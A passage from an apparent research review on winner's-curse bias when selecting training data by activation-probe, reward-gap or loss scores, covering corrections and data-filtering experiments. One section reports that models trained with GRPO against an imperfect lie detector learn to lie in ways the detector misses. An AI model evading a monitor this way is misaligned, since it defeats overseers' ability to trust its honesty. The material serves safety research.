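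Conditional likelihood treats each chosen candidate separately. It finds the true gap t that makes the measured gap d most probable, given that the measurement passed the cut-off c. The function to maximize is

L(t) = (1/σ) · φ((d − t)/σ) / [1 − Φ((c − t)/σ)]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a value below a given point. The denominator is the chance that a candidate with true gap t passes the cut-off. At the maximum, d − t equals the average overstatement among passing candidates with true gap t. In the running example, where c is 2.33, the method gives very different results from linear shrinkage:

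| Measured gap | Linear shrinkage | Conditional likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 1.20 | −4.3 |
| 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| 3.50 | 1.75 | 3.41 |

Linear shrinkage is right on average in this pool. Conditional likelihood overcorrects the gap of 2.40 because a measured gap so close to the cut-off would be most typical of a candidate with a very low true gap. It barely corrects the gap of 3.50 because it ignores the rest of the pool, where true gaps above 3 are extremely rare. Geneticists usually select large values of either sign, and their version of the formula pulls estimates near the cut-off towards zero, not far below zero.

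No adjustment can make the formula unbiased for every true value. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner’s Curse in Genetic Studies*, proved that no unbiased estimator of the true effect exists once the estimate has to pass a significance cut-off. Corrected estimates can also vary widely. The paper cites an earlier method whose results implied that a replication study needed from about 500 to 100,000 people, when 1,261 would have been enough. Xu and colleagues got more stable estimates in low-power studies by adding a prior probability that the true effect is exactly zero.

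Bootstrap corrections simulate the selection to estimate how much it inflates the chosen gaps. Forde and colleagues use a fast version, which would work as follows for a pool of training examples.

1. For every candidate, draw a simulated gap from a normal distribution centred on its measured gap, with the error variance σ².
2. Rank the candidates by simulated gap.
3. At each rank, subtract the candidate's original measured gap from its simulated gap. The difference estimates the overstatement at that rank.
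4. Smooth these differences across the ranking and subtract them from the original gaps at the same ranks.

For the top 1% in the running example, the bootstrap removes 1.09 of the overstatement and leaves an average gap of 1.58, compared with a true average of 1.33. It removes too little because it treats the measured gaps as the true ones, and the measured gaps are more spread out.

To test the methods on real data, Forde and colleagues randomly split the UK Biobank, a large health database, into halves of about 166,000 people. They searched one half for genetic variants linked to a trait and used the other half for replication. In one search for body mass index, 6,908 variants passed the usual significance cut-off, and 71% of these had a smaller estimated effect in the replication half. The mean squared error of the uncorrected estimates was 0.00065. The bootstrap cut it to 0.00033, while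 the three conditional-likelihood methods raised it to between 0.00071 and 0.00167.

Across four genetic studies, two of body mass index and two of height, the bootstrap reduced the mean squared error by about 40% on average. Methods related to Tweedie's formula performed similarly, and Forde and colleagues found none of them clearly best. The comparison gives developers a reason to use a method that draws on the whole pool instead of conditional likelihood. It does not show how accurate any of these methods would be for probe scores, whose errors may be less regular than those of genetic studies.

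### Candidates with related errors

Most of these corrections work best when the candidates' measurement errors are independent. Errors on training examples are often related, because a probe that overrates one text will probably overrate similar ones.

Tan and colleagues worked out the simple case in which all true gaps are equal and every pair of errors correlates at r. The expected overstatement at each rank is then √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors. At r = 0.36 the factor is 0.8, so a correction that assumes independence subtracts 25% too much. The part of the error that all candidates share shifts every gap by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which ones rank highest. It also shifts the pool mean, so comparing candidates with each other can't remove it.

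Groups of near-duplicates cause a different problem. The expected true gap for a single measured gap may still be right, but the top of the ranking contains far fewer independent signals than examples. In Forde and colleagues' analysis of type 2 diabetes, 31 variants passed the cut-off in one half of the data, but they represented very few independent signals, and 29 of them had larger estimates in the replication half. Every correction made the estimates worse. A follow-up analysis suggested that the better methods need at least 30 independent signals. If the chosen 1,000 examples are variations on 20 texts, a correction could fail in the same way.

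Tan and colleagues handle dependence by resampling the original data, which preserves the relationships between errors. A developer could adapt this by resampling the probe's labelled examples, retraining the probe each time and scoring the whole pool again. This takes little computation with stored activations and a linear probe. The developer would then compare each retrained probe's largest gaps with the original probe's gaps for the same texts, to estimate how much the limited training sample inflates the largest gaps. This comparison can't detect mistakes common to all the labelled examples, because they affect every retrained probe as well as the original.

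### Measuring the chosen examples again

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing examples with one measurement and estimating their gaps with another. Errors in the second measurement that are independent of the first measurement add no selection bias to the average gap. The remaining bias depends on what the two measurements have in common.

Suppose the frozen error in the running example has a variance of 0.2, half of it specific to the probe and half shared by all probes trained on similar labels. All the readings use the same scale.

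| Second measurement of the chosen 1,000 | Average gap | Remaining excess |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original reading) | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Same probe, new responses | 1.87 | 0.53 |
| Second probe, new responses | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Independent human grading | 1.33 | 0 |

Human grading is expensive, but estimating an average doesn't require many grades. In this example, grading 200 randomly chosen members of the 1,000 would give the mean true gap to within about 0.07 with 95% confidence, before allowing for the graders' random mistakes. The sample needs to be random because picking the most striking examples would introduce a new selection bias.

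If several responses per prompt already exist, the developer can set some aside for estimation. Suppose there are four responses for each candidate. Choosing the top 1% by the average gap over all four gives a mean true gap of 1.51. Choosing by the average over three and keeping the fourth for estimation lowers the mean true gap only slightly, to 1.49.

Another option is to measure a random part of the pool twice and fit a curve that predicts the second gap from the first. Deng and colleagues describe this approach for online experiments, where each half of the users provides one measurement. The developer can then apply the curve to the chosen examples without measuring them again. A flexible curve can follow a heavy tail if there is enough data there. If both measurements come from the same probe, the curve predicts that probe's next reading, including any error that repeats on every measurement.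 To predict the true gap, the developer can use human grades as the second measurement.

Data thinning splits one measurement into two by adding artificial noise. For each candidate, the developer draws a random number W from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance kσ², where σ² is the variance of the original errors and k is a number the developer chooses. The developer then ranks candidates by d + W and estimates their gaps from d − W/k. If the original errors are normal, the errors in these two quantities are independent.

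With k = 0.25 in the running example, the noisier ranking lowers the mean true gap of the chosen 1,000 from 1.33 to 1.26. The second quantity estimates this lower mean without selection bias, with a standard error of about 0.05. Thinning works even for preference pairs, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of σ². Because repeated readings of a pair are identical, the developer has to estimate σ² by comparing readings with ground truth.

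### Intervals for the largest gaps

A developer may also want to report the uncertainty in an individual gap, for instance when presenting the highest-ranked example in a paper. The usual 95% interval is wrong for a gap chosen for its size because it ignores the selection.

The simplest valid approach is to make the intervals wide enough that, with 95% probability, all 100,000 contain their true gaps. Because the candidate with the largest measured gap is one of the 100,000, its interval then has at least a 95% chance of containing its true gap. With an error standard deviation of 0.71, each interval must extend about 3.55 on either side of the measured gap, compared with 1.39 for an ordinary interval. For the largest measured gap, about 4.4, the interval runs from 0.9 to 8.0.

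Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose the zoom correction, which narrows such intervals by concentrating on candidates that could plausibly have won. The interval approaches the ordinary one when one candidate is far ahead, and is nearly as wide as the simple version when many are close together. The method allows any dependence between the errors and extends to the top k candidates. In the running example, the errors are large compared with the differences between candidates, so the correction hardly helps and the lower end of the winner's interval stays at 0.9.

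Other methods work out the distribution of the winner's measurement given that it won. According to Zrnic and Fithian, the resulting intervals are often very wide and have infinite expected length. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed a hybrid that first builds simultaneous intervals and then applies the conditional correction within them. Its intervals are considerably narrower than those of the purely conditional method, but it requires normal errors with a covariance that is known or can be estimated.

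These intervals make no assumption about how the true gaps are distributed. A developer who accepts the normal model can use the pool to get a much narrower interval. Shrinkage gives the top candidate an expected true gap of 2.2, with a 95% interval of 2.2 ± 0.98, or about 1.2 to 3.2. This interval is valid after selection if the model is right, but it will probably miss the true gap if the probe has badly mismeasured the top candidate.

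## Experiments that choose training data by activation scores

A developer can test a ranking by retraining. Researchers usually remove the top-scored examples from a dataset, or train on those examples alone, and then measure how often the model shows the behaviour.

The result depends on more than the error in the scores. Suppose each example changes the behaviour in proportion to its true gap, by an amount k per unit. By the breeder's equation, training on n chosen examples instead of n random ones then changes the behaviour by

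k × n × reliability × mean measured gap

where the gaps are distances from the pool mean. The experimenter knows n and the mean measured gap but not k or the reliability. A weak effect could come from noisy scores or from a behaviour that single examples hardly influence. A clear advantage over random selection shows that the reliability is above zero, but not how high it is.

### Training on the top-scored examples

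Kowal and colleagues tested several scores on data that causes emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad response makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Their four datasets covered opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. Half of the responses in each were ordinary and half were bad, such as code with security holes or sums with mistakes. They scored every example, retrained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on selected parts of the data, and had a language model judge how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained models were.

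Two of the four scores were the projection difference and a shortcut for it that leaves out the model's own response. The other two were influence functions, which use gradients, and a version of them that targets a direction in the activations.

Removing the highest-scored examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the full mixture. Training on the full insecure code dataset produced an "evil" score near 1%, and training on a subset chosen by influence produced about ten times that.

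This comparison favours the scores because any score that can tell the two halves apart will fill its top 20% mostly with bad examples, and training on those should have more effect than training on a half-bad mixture. Kowal and colleagues also don't describe a control trained on a random subset of the same size, and dataset size can matter by itself. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that training on a random 5% of a dataset of bad career advice made a model slightly more misaligned than training on the whole dataset.

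The projection scores worked well when the bad data resembled the evaluation, as with opinions and medical advice. They were unreliable on the mathematics data, where the shortcut sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum may not score as "evil" on a probe, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model worse. The probe may have measured the true gap correctly if that gap means how evil a response is, but it has a frozen error if the gap means the effect of training on the response.

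Scores based on the same direction correlated more strongly with each other than with influence functions, but any error in that direction would affect all of them.

Kowal and colleagues also filtered OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of the English data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Without a random 5% for comparison, it is unclear how much of this result came from the ranking and how much from using less data.

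Paulo and colleagues tested the whole ranking. They sorted 5,900 examples of bad advice by gradient-based scores, divided them into tenths and trained a separate model on each tenth. Compared with a random tenth, the lowest-scored tenth produced about 20 percentage points less misalignment and the highest-scored about 20 points more. Misalignment rose across the whole range of scores, though not perfectly steadily.

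None of the probe studies used this design, although it would suit them. If the normal model holds and the effect of training is proportional to the true gap, the outcome should rise linearly with the average score of each tenth. If many of the top-ranked examples are ones the probe misread, the line should flatten or turn down at the high end. In a pool of 100,000, seeing what happens in the highest 1% would require bins narrower than a tenth at the top.

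### Removing flagged pairs from a preference dataset

The bad examples in those experiments were deliberate, but Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, looked for the source of an accidental problem. After supervised fine-tuning, the open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After DPO on about 378,000 preference pairs, it often complied with them if the prompt included a formatting instruction.

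The researchers built the probe's direction from 150 computer-generated prompts on which the two versions of the model behaved differently. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations for the earlier version's refusal from those for the later version's harmful response, then averaged the 150 differences. For every training pair, they likewise subtracted the average activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. Finally, they ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, which measures how closely each pair's difference aligns with the probe's direction.

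Cosine similarity divides the gap between the two probe readings by the overall size of the difference in activations. A pair with a small gap can therefore rank high if its activations differ little in other directions.

After each change to the data, the researchers repeated DPO and had GPT-5-mini judge responses to 120 prompts from real users.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
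|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

The control runs removed equal numbers of pairs at random. Removing 30,000 pairs worked better with the probe's ranking than with an LLM judge's or a gradient-based one. But when the fewest pairs were removed, both alternatives worked better than the probe.

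Large errors at the top of the probe's ranking could explain this reversal, but so could ordinary variation between training runs. The pairs that Goodfire describes are evidence against the first explanation. In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, it was the other way round. If the probe had misread half of the pairs at the top, the chance of all five being correct would be only 1 in 32. But these five pairs don't show the error rate further down the ranking, and 30,000 pairs are 8% of the dataset, a much looser cut-off than the top 1%.

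Swapping the labels of flagged pairs is riskier than removing the pairs, because swapping the labels of a misread pair teaches the model the wrong preference. Swapping reduced harmful responses even more than removal did, so the flagged pairs must have favoured such responses on balance. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's performance in mathematics.

The third result gives some direct evidence of error. The DPO data came from 20 language models, and the researchers used four ranking methods to find the four models that contributed most to the problem. Each method produced a different set, so at most one could be fully correct.

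Bhalla and colleagues predicted what DPO would change before running it, using gaps averaged over many preference pairs, which are easier to measure than the gap of a single pair. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They grouped related features, measured how much more active each group was in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and compared this with the change in a model's own responses after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the changes for patterns across the dataset and 58% for patterns tied to a particular kind of prompt.

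These figures are weak evidence about the reliability of individual gaps. In the running example, the error in a single gap has a standard deviation of 0.71. Some prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. If the errors are independent, an average over 260 pairs has an error of only about 0.04. Noisy gaps can therefore produce accurate averages, except where the features are wrong in the same way across a whole type of text.

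For the dataset-wide patterns, Bhalla and colleagues also split the data into two halves and kept only patterns with the same sign in both. This check is lenient because pure noise passes it half the time, and it doesn't filter out errors common to both halves.

### When removal does no better than chance

Experiments on OLMo 3 7B in July 2026 gave a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained a version of the model from before supervised fine-tuning on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the usual dataset. They chose behaviours that became more common, such as refusing requests, telling users their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue and using bold type. For each behaviour, they scored the training examples with a probe, a second activation-based score, influence functions and an LLM judge. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained the model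 and compared it with one trained after removing examples at random.

Removing the top-scored examples was generally no better than removing random ones, whichever score was used. Refusal was the main exception. Removing the top-scored examples made it less common, and adding such examples to a training set that otherwise contained only coding problems brought it back.

The researchers first tested their methods on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which were the known bad data, and 6,000 ordinary examples. Each method removed 6,000 documents.

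| How they chose the 6,000 documents | Risky documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Second activation score | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The middle column measures the error in the scores directly, so it allows a rough estimate of the probe's reliability. The probe placed 76% of the risky documents in the top half of its ranking. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the group averages must be d = 1.44 standard deviations apart. With a share p of risky documents, the difference between the groups then accounts for this share of the variance:

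reliability = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

For p = 0.5, this gives 0.34. The calculation treats all risky documents as equally bad, so it counts any real differences among them as error.

The formula also shows why a score looks more reliable on a balanced test bed than in a pool where risky documents are rare. If only 1% of the documents in a pool were risky, the same probe would have a reliability of 0.02. About 17% of its top-scored 1% would be risky, compared with 1% expected by chance, but most of the chosen documents would still be harmless.

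Filtering with influence functions removed more risky documents than filtering with the second activation score, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. This may be because training runs vary, or because some risky documents affect misalignment more than others. Paulo and colleagues found clear evidence that some examples matter more in a dataset made up entirely of bad career advice. With 12 training runs per condition, removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed the misalignment rate of 45%. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

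They also mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, a text classifier, told the two apart almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence functions), but influence functions were at least as good for choosing what to remove. A score that labels examples accurately may therefore not be the best guide to their effect.

The OLMo 3 researchers think that removal failed because broad behaviours do not come from a few documents. On this view, almost any of the fine-tuning data moves the model into the role of an assistant, and many behaviours come with that role. Three findings support this:

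- Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, still produced many of the behaviours.
- Deleting bold formatting from training documents did not reduce the model's use of bold type.
- When the researchers gave the earlier model the beginning of an assistant's answer and let it continue, it already showed most of the behaviours.

If this explanation is right, k is close to zero for such behaviours, and even a perfect score would do no better than chance. Validating feelings is harder to explain this way. In the third test, fine-tuning seemed to have genuinely taught only refusal and validating feelings, yet removing the top-scored examples did not get rid of validating feelings. Error in the scores remains a plausible reason that the removal failed.

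The result for bold type is also in doubt. In the original experiments, the use of bold rose from 29% before fine-tuning to 96% after. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude measured 69% before fine-tuning and found that deleting bold formatting from the right documents did help. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle mistakes and that its questions may have differed from the original ones.

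The evaluation used 100 questions per behaviour. If half of a model's answers show a behaviour, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 7 points, so the evaluation could easily miss a real reduction of 10 points.

Other work confirms that finding the responsible data does not always make a behaviour easy to remove. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, an article about the same work as Bhalla and colleagues' paper, describes two problems that the researchers traced to groups of Dolci pairs. After DPO, the model invented more web links and flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions. Changing the data or the training only partly reduced either problem. In a controlled test, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in 5% of the training data and then deleted the words that expressed them. For diffuse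 traits such as cheerfulness, deleting words worked less well than their other methods.

A null result alone therefore does not show that the scores are noisy. To find out, the researchers would also have to grade some of the top-scored documents for whether they express the behaviour.

### A large score is not the same as room to improve

Even an error-free score can lead a developer to choose the wrong examples. In their experiments on unanswerable questions, Luo and colleagues also used a probe to choose examples. They trained the probe to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, using data separate from the fine-tuning set, and selected the examples with the highest readings. They then rewrote the responses either to decline to answer or to give an answer. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random examples and an equal number chosen by influence functions.

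Rewriting the examples chosen by the probe as refusals had little additional effect. Rewriting them as answers had a large effect early in training that later faded. When the examples were chosen by influence, both kinds of rewriting had strong, lasting effects.

This asymmetry is hard to explain by noise, because a purely random score should perform like random selection in both directions. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of the examples with the highest readings already had responses that declined to answer, so rewriting them to decline would change little, while rewriting them to answer would change much more. The examples chosen by influence had probe readings that were above average but not the most extreme.

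Suppose a response's tendency to decline is a number between 0 and 1, and rewriting raises it to 1. A response that starts at 0.95 gains only 0.05, while one that starts at 0.4 gains 0.6. Ranking responses from highest to lowest reading puts the first ahead of the second, even if both readings are exactly right.

The projection difference avoids part of this problem because it compares the training response with the model's own response. A developer who plans to rewrite the training response needs to measure the gap between the new response and the old one instead.

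### Lie detectors in preference training

A probe can also influence which response in a pair counts as preferred. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. They trained a linear lie detector on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. The labels simulate a cheap reviewer, who usually prefers lies, and an expensive reviewer, who usually prefers the truth but sees only responses that the detector flags.

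A truthful response has a reward of 1, a lie that the detector misses has a reward of 2, and a lie that it catches has a reward of −1. The probability that the lie becomes the preferred response is

exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

which is 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, but their formula yields 12%.) The true positive rate r is the share of lies that the detector catches. The share of pairs whose label favours the lie is therefore 0.73(1 − r) + 0.12r, or 18% when r is 0.9 and 30% when r is 0.7.

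Models trained with DPO on these labels stayed mostly honest. At a true positive rate of 82%, they lied in about 15% of their responses, even though 23% of the labels favoured the lie. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model learns from rewards for its own responses. Models trained with it lied in 8% of their responses at a true positive rate of 95%, but in more than 85% at rates below about 75%. Training against an imperfect detector can thus teach a model to lie in ways that the detector misses.

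The false positive rate is the share of truthful responses that the detector wrongly flags. Cundy and Gleave set the detector's threshold using about 300 validation examples, which they found too few for fine control. Even a threshold that produced no false positives on those examples caught 50–60% of lies, so they could not set a lower true positive rate. At such a threshold, the false positive rate on the full dataset was about 0.1%, which is too low to measure reliably with so few examples.

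*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters. At a true positive rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This measure depends on the detector because it excludes the lies that the detector catches.

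They also changed the detector's training data. The table below shows how many truthful responses each detector wrongly flagged when it caught 90% of lies, as Hollinsworth and colleagues report in a summary of the work. MASK contains situations that pressure a model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts contains simple factual statements. The last column assumes that 5% of all responses are lies, which is an illustrative figure, not the study's.

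| Detector's training data | Model family | False positive rate | Share of flagged responses that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Llama | 0.3% | 94% |
| MASK | Llama | 3.7% | 56% |
| TrueFalseFacts | Llama | 14% | 25% |
| Same dataset | Qwen | 1.9% | 71% |
| MASK | Qwen | 43–67% | 7–10% |

This is some of the most direct evidence of frozen error in probe scores. The detectors in the table all catch the same share of lies, but those trained on other data wrongly flag far more truthful responses. If a developer used a Qwen detector trained on MASK to collect lies, most of the responses collected would be truthful.

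A probe's accuracy can also depend on the source of the text. A detector trained on other models' responses flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful responses at high true positive rates. The projection difference may have a similar problem because it compares responses from two different sources. If the difference in source shifts the probe's scores by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt, the error changes the ranking.

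Large detector errors do not always make the trained model less honest. A cheaper version of the method skips the reviewer and gives every flagged response a reward of −1, even if it is truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no loss of honesty with this version, even when a detector trained on MASK flagged up to about half of the truthful responses. A possible reason is that the labels still favour the truth more often than not. Under the reward formula, they do so in about 69% of pairs if the detector flags 99% of the lies and, independently, half of the truthful responses.

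### Controls, separate data and independent outcomes

A random-selection control shows whether the ranking has an effect beyond changing the amount of data. Training the probe on separate data prevents it from fitting quirks of the examples it will rank. Measuring the outcome without the probe keeps the frozen probe's errors from counting as success.

| Study | Random-selection control | Probe trained on separate data | Outcome measured without the probe |
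|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | None described | Yes for projection scores; gradient scores used evaluation responses | Yes, an LLM judge |
| Goodfire (OLMo 2) | Yes | Yes, 150 generated prompts | Yes, GPT-5-mini |
| Bhalla and colleagues (predictions) | Not applicable, since they selected no examples | Yes, general text and conversations | No for the predictions; separate safety tests |
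| OLMo 3 experiments | Yes | Yes, generated responses | Yes, an LLM judge |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes, several random sets | Yes | Yes, share of unanswerable questions declined |
| Cundy and Gleave | No, they varied the detector's accuracy | Yes, a separate 5% | Yes, GPT-4o |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | No, they varied the detector's accuracy | Yes | Partly, since the main measure counts only undetected lies |

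The work on OLMo 2, the OLMo 3 experiments and the study by Luo and colleagues meet all three conditions, though independence is weaker in the first two. GPT-5-mini helped choose the prompts for the OLMo 2 probe and later graded the finished models. In the OLMo 3 experiments, the rubric for grading answers also guided the responses used to train the probe. In both cases, the same mistakes can therefore affect both the selection and the outcome.

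One of these three studies found a large reduction in one behaviour, another found no advantage for most behaviours, and the third found an effect that depended on the direction of the rewriting. Because the studies differ in behaviour, model and intervention as well as in their scores, these results cannot show which study's scores contained more error. Only the OLMo 3 test bed reports how many of the top-scored examples actually had the property. Retraining took the most resources in the OLMo 3 experiments, so grading a few hundred of the chosen examples would probably have added little to the total.

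## Experiments that choose training data by reward gap or loss

Researchers also choose training data by a reward model's scores or by a model's loss on each example. Like probe scores, these contain error, so the most extreme ones are exaggerated. Some studies of these methods compared the largest, middle and lowest gaps within one dataset, or tightened the selection step by step. Few of the experiments with activation scores did either. The studies' conclusions appear to conflict, since some recommend large gaps and others small ones.

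### Explicit and implicit reward gaps

An explicit reward gap comes from a separate reward model r, which scores both responses in a preference pair:

explicit gap = r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)

An implicit reward gap comes from the probabilities of a language model that has had preference training:

implicit gap = β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

The implicit gap is the quantity inside the DPO loss. It is large when training has already moved the model π towards the preferred response, and negative when training has moved it towards the rejected one.

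When DPO begins, π and π₀ are the same model, so every implicit gap is zero. Researchers therefore compute the gap with another model that has already been trained with DPO, or use the implicit reward from SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model. This reward is the log-probability of a response divided by the response's length, times β.

When a probe scores both responses in a pair, the difference between its scores is an explicit gap, with the probe in place of the reward model. None of the studies below used probes, so their results apply to probes only to the extent that probes make similar errors.

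*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit and explicit reward gaps on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. Some pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative explicit ones. Either at least one of the scores has low reliability, or the two measure different things. The paper also compared two reward models with similar benchmark results. Some pairs selected for their large gaps under one model were ambiguous by the other's scores, as regression to the mean would predict.

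Reward models also disagree with many of the labels in existing data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of pairs in popular preference datasets, the rejected response scores at least as high as the preferred one.

### Evidence for large gaps

*Less is More* contains the most direct comparison. The researchers ranked the pairs in three datasets by each kind of gap and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from the top, middle or bottom of each ranking. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and HH contains conversations about helpfulness and harm. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

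| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest explicit gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative explicit gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
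| Highest combined score | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with large gaps worked better than training on pairs with gaps near zero in five of the six comparisons. The exception is TL;DR, where the pairs with the largest implicit gaps also did 16 percentage points worse than random ones. With 400 test prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain it. On HH, the pairs with the largest explicit gaps did no better than random ones, although the reward model had performed very well on a standard benchmark. The researchers attribute this to the data being unfamiliar to the reward model, which would make it a case of frozen error.

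These results don't cover the very largest gaps, because the researchers removed outliers with extreme values before they ranked the pairs.

The combined score uses both gaps. It converts each gap m into a probability p that the label is right, by clipping m to a range from L to U and taking (m − L)/(U − L). It then combines the probabilities as

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

If both sources give 0.9, the result is 0.988. If one gives 0.98 and the other 0.3, the result is 0.955, so the pair with two high scores ranks higher. An error in one score alone is then less likely to give a pair a top rank. The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent, and it becomes overconfident if they share errors. The combined score was the only method that came close to the best result on all three datasets.

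The paper also makes a theoretical argument in which selection bias is useful. Errors in the labels make a model learn weaker preferences than the true ones. Pairs with large measured gaps tend to have positive errors, which exaggerate the preference and counteract this weakening, but the two effects need not be equal in size. The paper notes that training on clearly separated pairs requires early stopping or regularization, because the model can keep lowering its loss by making its preferences more extreme.

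Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assumed an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth, to set aside the question of whether the reward model is right. Pairs with large reward gaps consistently gave better results than pairs with small ones for reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning, particularly with smaller base models. The advantage persisted when they added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat training on all of them.

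The oracle result fits the normal model, in which noise reduces the benefit of selection but doesn't reverse it. It is weaker evidence about frozen error, because an oracle has no consistent preference for the wrong kind of text. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) also favour large gaps. They tested large gaps as a filter on three open models and obtained more accurate reward models.

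### Evidence for small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. Their argument starts from the size of a DPO update, which is proportional to

σ(−implicit gap)

This weight is 0.5 when the implicit gap is zero and 0.02 when it is 4. The model should therefore learn the most from pairs with small gaps.

They computed implicit gaps with a Llama 3 model already trained on preferences and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps in each of four datasets. They then trained a different model on these pairs with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's. The length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers, were 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points higher than with a random 10% of pairs.

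The gains over random selection are small. The study also tested a method described as favouring pairs with a large gap according to the language model and low uncertainty in the reward model. With the same amount of data, the small-gap pairs gave length-controlled win rates 1.3 to 3.1 points higher than this method, which never beat random selection on that measure. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gap size, because the method also selects for low uncertainty. Part of the gain from small-gap selection may come from length. The small-gap pairs were longer than average, and choosing the longest 10% of one dataset produced about a quarter of small-gap selection's advantage over random selection in a test of reward-model accuracy.

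The argument about update size applies to the model being trained, but the researchers measured the gaps with another model. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that when training begins from the reference model, every pair, whatever its score gap, starts with the same weight of 0.5. The weights differ only once the model starts to learn.

The method also selects more extreme pairs than its description suggests. Qi and colleagues rank gaps by signed value, so the lowest 10% may not be the pairs closest to zero. If the dataset contains enough negative gaps, the method picks the most negative ones, where the scoring model rates the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. Some of these pairs will have reversed labels, and others will have been scored wrongly.

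On a dataset of 385,000 pairs, a reward model trained on the lowest 10% was 70.6% accurate, about the same as one trained on everything (70.1%), but accuracy fell to 62.8% with the lowest 5%. More errors at the extreme could explain the drop, but so could having half as much data. Training on a random 5% would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Ranking by the distance between the gaps

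Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two recommendations. If training is meant to make the implicit gap match the explicit one, the pairs worth training on are those where the explicit gap is much larger than the implicit gap. The obvious score is

explicit gap − implicit gap

In one pair from their data, the reward model's error inflated the distance between the explicit and implicit gaps. The reward model scored an incorrect answer higher, with an explicit gap of 6.2. The language model correctly favoured the other answer, with an implicit gap of −5.5. The distance was therefore 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which put the mislabelled pair near the top of the ranking.

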